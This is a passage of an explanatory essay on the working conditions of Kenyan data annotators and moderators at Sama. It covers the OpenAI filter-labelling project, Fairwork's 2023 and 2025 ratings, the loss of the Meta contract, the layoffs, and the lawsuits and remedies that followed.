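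TheWrap also describes the OpenAI project as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and developers use the results to adjust the chatbot itself. Perrigo's documents and OpenAI's statement instead describe labels for a separate filter. ChatGPT needed people for both kinds of work, but the evidence shows Sama's team working only on the filter.

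### How much does AI depend on this labour?

In the extract, Graham and his co-authors write that without workers training algorithms "we would not have AI tools such as ChatGPT". This claim is reasonable if they mean the product OpenAI released in November 2022. GPT-3 could already write fluent text, but Perrigo argues it was hard to sell while it kept producing abuse.

The claim is too strong if it means that language models learn mainly from labels. In the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in existing text, which already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. ChatGPT also didn't depend on these particular workers, since OpenAI could have hired another outsourcing firm, which is also why workers like them have so little bargaining power.

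The book's claim that annotation takes up roughly 80 percent of the time spent on training AI is weaker, because in the journal article that figure is the share of project time spent on all data work, including collecting, curating, verifying and annotating data. The article's source is a 2019 report by Cognilytica Research, published three years before ChatGPT, so the figure should not be applied to today's language models.

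The 2025 and 2026 research on African data workers doesn't give a better number. The surveys by AlgorithmWatch and WageIndicator show that companies still buy this kind of work in Kenya, but they don't measure how many labels or hours go into a language model. Developers can now also use one model to label text for another, which may have reduced the need for people to read every example, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much. Muldoon and colleagues note that OpenAI released no information about the data behind GPT-4, and Perrigo found that the company does not name its outsourcing firms.

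In more recent interviews with Abdelkadir and colleagues, moderators said they wanted software to handle the most disturbing posts, or at least to sort them and warn people what was coming. One moderator, Mahdi, doubted that AI could be relied on completely and suggested that a few moderators with longer breaks should check the most dangerous material.

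## Have conditions improved, and what does Graham think would improve them?

Conditions at Sama improved in some ways between 2023 and 2025. Base pay rose, screen monitoring ended and contracts became longer. But many of the workers Fairwork interviewed were afraid to complain, and workers still waited without pay between contracts. Meta ended a major contract in April 2026, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, about a third of its Kenyan workforce. By November the company was winding down.

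### How the score went from 0 to 5 to 3

Each of Fairwork's five principles has two thresholds, worth one point each. For pay, the first is the legal minimum wage for all hours worked, and the second is a living wage. A company can't earn the second point without the first, and it usually has to meet every requirement a threshold lists. Fairwork also withholds a point when it lacks evidence, so a missing point doesn't always mean a company fell short.

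Sama scored no points in August 2023. By December it had sent more evidence and made or promised 24 changes, and Cant and colleagues gave it five points. In October 2025, Fairwork gave it three.

| Principle | 2023 | 2025 | Why Sama missed points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | Its living wage left out food for dependants |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | Casual workers had no paid leave or health insurance |
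| Contracts | 1 | 1 | It offered no permanent contracts |
| Management | 0 | 0 | Workers still reported bullying and feared retaliation |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | It recognised no independent body of workers |

Fairwork applied a stricter test in 2025 than in 2023, so the lower score doesn't prove that conditions got worse. In 2023 it gave some points for promises, such as making one-year contracts the default. In 2025 it counted only policies and practices already in place, and it couldn't confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes. One-year contracts had not become the default. Cant and colleagues had listed time off in return for overtime as a change Sama had already made, but Fairwork recorded it as a new revision in 2025. Muldoon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that conversations with workers had verified the changes, but that check evidently missed some gaps.

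Fairwork also doesn't attribute either lost point to a cut in pay or benefits. Sama's minimum salaries rose, and Fairwork objected to how they were calculated. It doesn't say that casual workers lost leave or insurance they once had.

Fairwork also gathered its evidence differently. Sama agreed to the follow-up but did not let the researchers visit its centres or survey all its staff, so Fairwork looked for interviewees through unions, worker organisations and a public call on social media. It chose 32 of the several dozen people who came forward, giving priority to those who had worked at Sama within the past year. Mophat Okinyi, the former quality analyst on the OpenAI project, helped with recruitment. Nobody had to speak in the employer's meeting rooms this time, but people with complaints are more likely to answer a public call, which may have made Sama look worse than in 2023, when the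 company itself invited part of the sample.

The 2025 score may be generous on the minimum wage. Interviewees said that time spent correcting tasks, attending meetings and staying on to meet targets could go unpaid. Sama then changed its overtime policy to pay for this time and told its staff. Fairwork accepted this as enough for the minimum wage point, although it could confirm only through later interviews whether workers received the money.

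### Pay and the living wage dispute

In August 2025 Sama raised its minimum monthly salary in Kenya by only 2 percent, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings ($238), but the new minimum is 29 percent above the base pay on the Kenyan payslip from 2023, before adjusting for inflation. In Gulu it raised the minimum from 819,495 to 850,814 Ugandan shillings ($247). The old minimum equaled Sama's living wage for 2022, so the company had kept it at 2022 prices for well over two years.

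Sama says it follows the Anker method, but Fairwork found that Sama's calculation left dependants out of food costs, which are usually a poor household's largest expense. Fairwork says the new minimums are below independent estimates but doesn't give those estimates, so the size of the gap is unclear. If Sama calculated its 2022 figures in the same way, the base pay that Graham's team recorded in 2023 was further below a real living wage than it appeared.

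Michael (a pseudonym), a 30-year-old who joined Sama in 2021, had recently received a pay rise. He said the rise had not kept up with the cost of living and that he still had to borrow.

### What changed at work

Sama showed Fairwork that its fixed-term contracts now lasted as long as the projects people worked on. Faith, a 26-year-old annotator, had a six-month contract, much better than the one-month contracts common in 2023. But Sama gave no permanent contracts, even to people who had been there for years, and no severance pay when it let a contract lapse. It also kept the bench. Access to paid sick leave improved slightly, as returning workers could take it straight away if they had previously worked at least two consecutive months in Kenya or one month in Uganda.

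Sama stopped using the screen monitoring software in 2023, and new mothers no longer had to work nights for at least five months after returning from leave. Some people still felt watched. David said managers controlled even toilet visits, and Michael said supervisors constantly walked the floor.

Workers still feared retaliation. One said managers answered requests for higher pay or shorter hours with "You have a choice; you can quit." Sama promised not to consider workers' complaints when deciding whether to renew their contracts, but in October 2025 it was too early to know whether this worked. Sama also adopted a policy that recognised the right to join a union and bargain collectively, but managers still ran the meetings where staff could raise concerns, and the company had taken no steps towards a collective agreement.

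### Why Graham's team blames competition

Muldoon and colleagues think the problem goes beyond Sama's managers. Clients can move annotation work from one country to another, and a small difference in price can decide who gets it. A firm that offers higher wages and longer contracts may lose the work to a cheaper rival. They therefore expect pay and conditions to worsen throughout the industry unless there is pressure from workers, campaigners, clients or the law to improve them. They see Sama's reforms in 2023 as evidence that such pressure can work.

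Clients didn't reliably reward Sama for its social mission. One employee told the researchers that some customers chose the company because of it, but that "in other instances, it can be a detriment". Fear of losing a client may have affected how Sama treated organisers. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, cites TIME's reporting on Daniel Motaung, a Facebook moderator who led an attempt to form a union in 2019. In his dismissal letter, Sama wrote that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

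Competition explains low pay and short contracts better than it explains some of the other findings from 2023. No client benefits when a manager demands sex in return for a job, and Sama could have dealt with that without becoming noticeably more expensive.

### How Sama lost the Meta contract

In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had been reviewing footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. It showed people having sex, using the toilet and handling bank details. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*, the workers labelled the footage to train Meta's AI to interpret what the glasses recorded. Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating (HapaKenya, 2026).

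Sama issued the redundancy notices on 16 April. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) explains that Sama had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi. TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi* quotes Sama's statement that "a significant number" of the 1,108 people were on the Meta work, which suggests that some worked on other projects.

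In a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reprinted, Meta said it had ended its work with Sama because they "don't meet our standards". Sama replied that it had consistently met the operational, security and quality standards its clients required. A Kenyan workers' organisation said Meta left because staff had spoken out, an allegation Meta did not address. Given the timing, the decision was probably connected to the publicity, but the public evidence doesn't show whether Meta was punishing the workers, reacting to a breach of confidentiality or trying to distance itself from a scandal.

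The episode strongly supports what Graham's team says about the power of clients. One decision by Meta left about a third of Sama's Kenyan staff facing redundancy. Meta also shaped their daily work. Grace, describing the arrangement from Sama's side, told Tech Policy Press that everything except the time tracking ran on Meta's software. The episode is much weaker evidence that suppliers compete by cutting labour costs, because none of the three explanations involved price.

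Something similar had happened in Spain, where wages are much higher. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that the Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 because its Meta contract had ended. The main unions could not keep the work there, but they negotiated a redundancy package. A smaller union later sued, calling the layoffs retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights.

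In April, Sama said it would continue with data annotation and model evaluation, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. On 9 November, Time (2026) reported that Sama, which was still facing lawsuits, was going into liquidation. Legal costs may have contributed, but the income lost with one of its most important clients probably mattered too, because Sama had been in court since 2022 and had lost that client only recently.

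### What Graham and his colleagues propose

Muldoon and colleagues argue that companies buying data work should demand decent conditions and stop imposing terms that lead to short contracts, heavy surveillance and extreme deadlines. This could be effective, since clients' requests had already brought some improvements at Sama.

Fairwork has turned this idea into a certification scheme. A client writes Fairwork's standards into its agreements with suppliers. Fairwork maps the supply chain, interviews workers and draws up a plan, then returns one or two years later to check the results. Companies earn an "Onboard" certificate during the first stage and an "Endorsed" one if the follow-up confirms lasting improvements. A company can get the first certificate before any supplier has changed anything, so it is little evidence of good conditions.

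Fairwork also asks universities, charities and businesses to sign a pledge. Those that join at the higher level commit to steps such as choosing better-rated companies where they can. For now they have few ratings to compare. In 2025 Fairwork named only three annotation firms it had assessed: Sama, Appen and Humans in the Loop.

The team also supports laws that make clients answerable for their suppliers, such as Germany's Supply Chain Act, which came into force in January 2023. According to Muldoon and colleagues, companies must analyse the human rights risks in their supply chains and make reasonable efforts to prevent violations, with fines of up to 8 million euros. A client can't escape a law like this by moving the work to another country, as it could with a stricter labour law in Kenya. But the Act covers only some companies, and many of Sama's best-known clients were American.

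### Objections to these remedies

Voluntary ratings depend heavily on the company's cooperation. Sama invited Fairwork in 2023 but kept the researchers out of its centres two years later. Fairwork could still interview workers and publish a lower score, but it could not make Sama let researchers in or keep its promises. A worse employer could refuse to take part.

Ratings can also miss important risks. Vota, who once supported impact sourcing, criticises the Rockefeller Foundation and the International Finance Corporation (the World Bank's private-sector arm) for promoting it without considering the risk that a single client might leave. The same criticism applies to Fairwork, since none of its ten thresholds covers dependence on one client. One threshold does require severance pay and consultation before redundancies, but Sama never earned that point.

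Sama's own safeguards also did not prevent the problem with the smart glasses. In 2022 the company set up an "ethics guild" to review new projects and reject harmful ones. Fairwork gave Sama its point for safe working conditions in October 2025, four months before the reports about intimate footage.

A more serious objection is that workers might lose their jobs because of higher costs or bad publicity. In the randomised trial in Nairobi, access to Sama jobs raised people's earnings substantially, so losing those jobs could do real harm. Vota points out that the trial followed people who left one at a time, and that nobody has measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills look for work at once.

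There is fairly strong evidence that bad publicity can lead to job losses. The Meta contract ended soon after the reports about the glasses, and managers blamed TIME's reporting when the OpenAI work ended in 2022. Workers shouldn't have to keep quiet about abuse to keep their jobs, which suggests that clients need obligations that apply when they end a contract as well as during it. Otherwise a client can respond to bad conditions by dropping the supplier, and the workers it meant to protect lose their income.

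The evidence about costs is weaker. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. At 45 hours a week, the 2025 Kenyan minimum salary is about $1.22 an hour, so a 15 percent rise would add 18 cents, or about 1.5 percent of that price. Ordinary annotation contracts probably pay less than OpenAI did, so the percentage would be larger for them. Still, wages at this level seem to be a small enough part of the price that raising them need not drive clients away.

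### Lawsuits, legislation and worker organisations

Kenyan courts have not yet decided whether Meta is liable for what happened to Sama's moderators. Motaung sued in May 2022, and 43 other moderators began a case in March 2023, according to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026). The moderators argue that Meta benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. The second case later grew to 185 claimants, including those with the PTSD diagnoses. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the country's courts could hear the cases against Meta. The claims of human trafficking and unfair dismissal remain allegations.

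Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a later suit in which 30 people are asking Meta and Sama for an average of 120 million shillings each. One of them accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who didn't comply.

Another well-known case against Meta in Kenya is about whether Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Ethiopia, not about labour. It was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026. In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that the Kenyan government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in digital services, so the government does have a reason to worry about losing clients.

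In 2025, Parliament was considering the Business Law (Amendment) Bill 2024, which could make it harder to bring such claims. Fairwork says the bill could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations. Thirty-five workers connected with the Africa Tech Workers movement challenged it in court. Sama's liquidation makes the question of liability more urgent, because a worker who wins against an insolvent contractor may never receive the money. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, raised this problem in November 2026. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that the group called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing, and objected to a system that leaves workers pursuing a contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work.

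Workers have organised outside the firms that employ them. In 2023, more than 150 agreed to form a union, and newer groups include the Data Labelers Association and Techworker Community Africa, which Okinyi founded. These groups can survive when an employer closes, and they have already helped researchers reach people whom Sama would not let them meet at work. But none had won recognition from Sama, so they could not bargain over the redundancies as the unions in Barcelona had.
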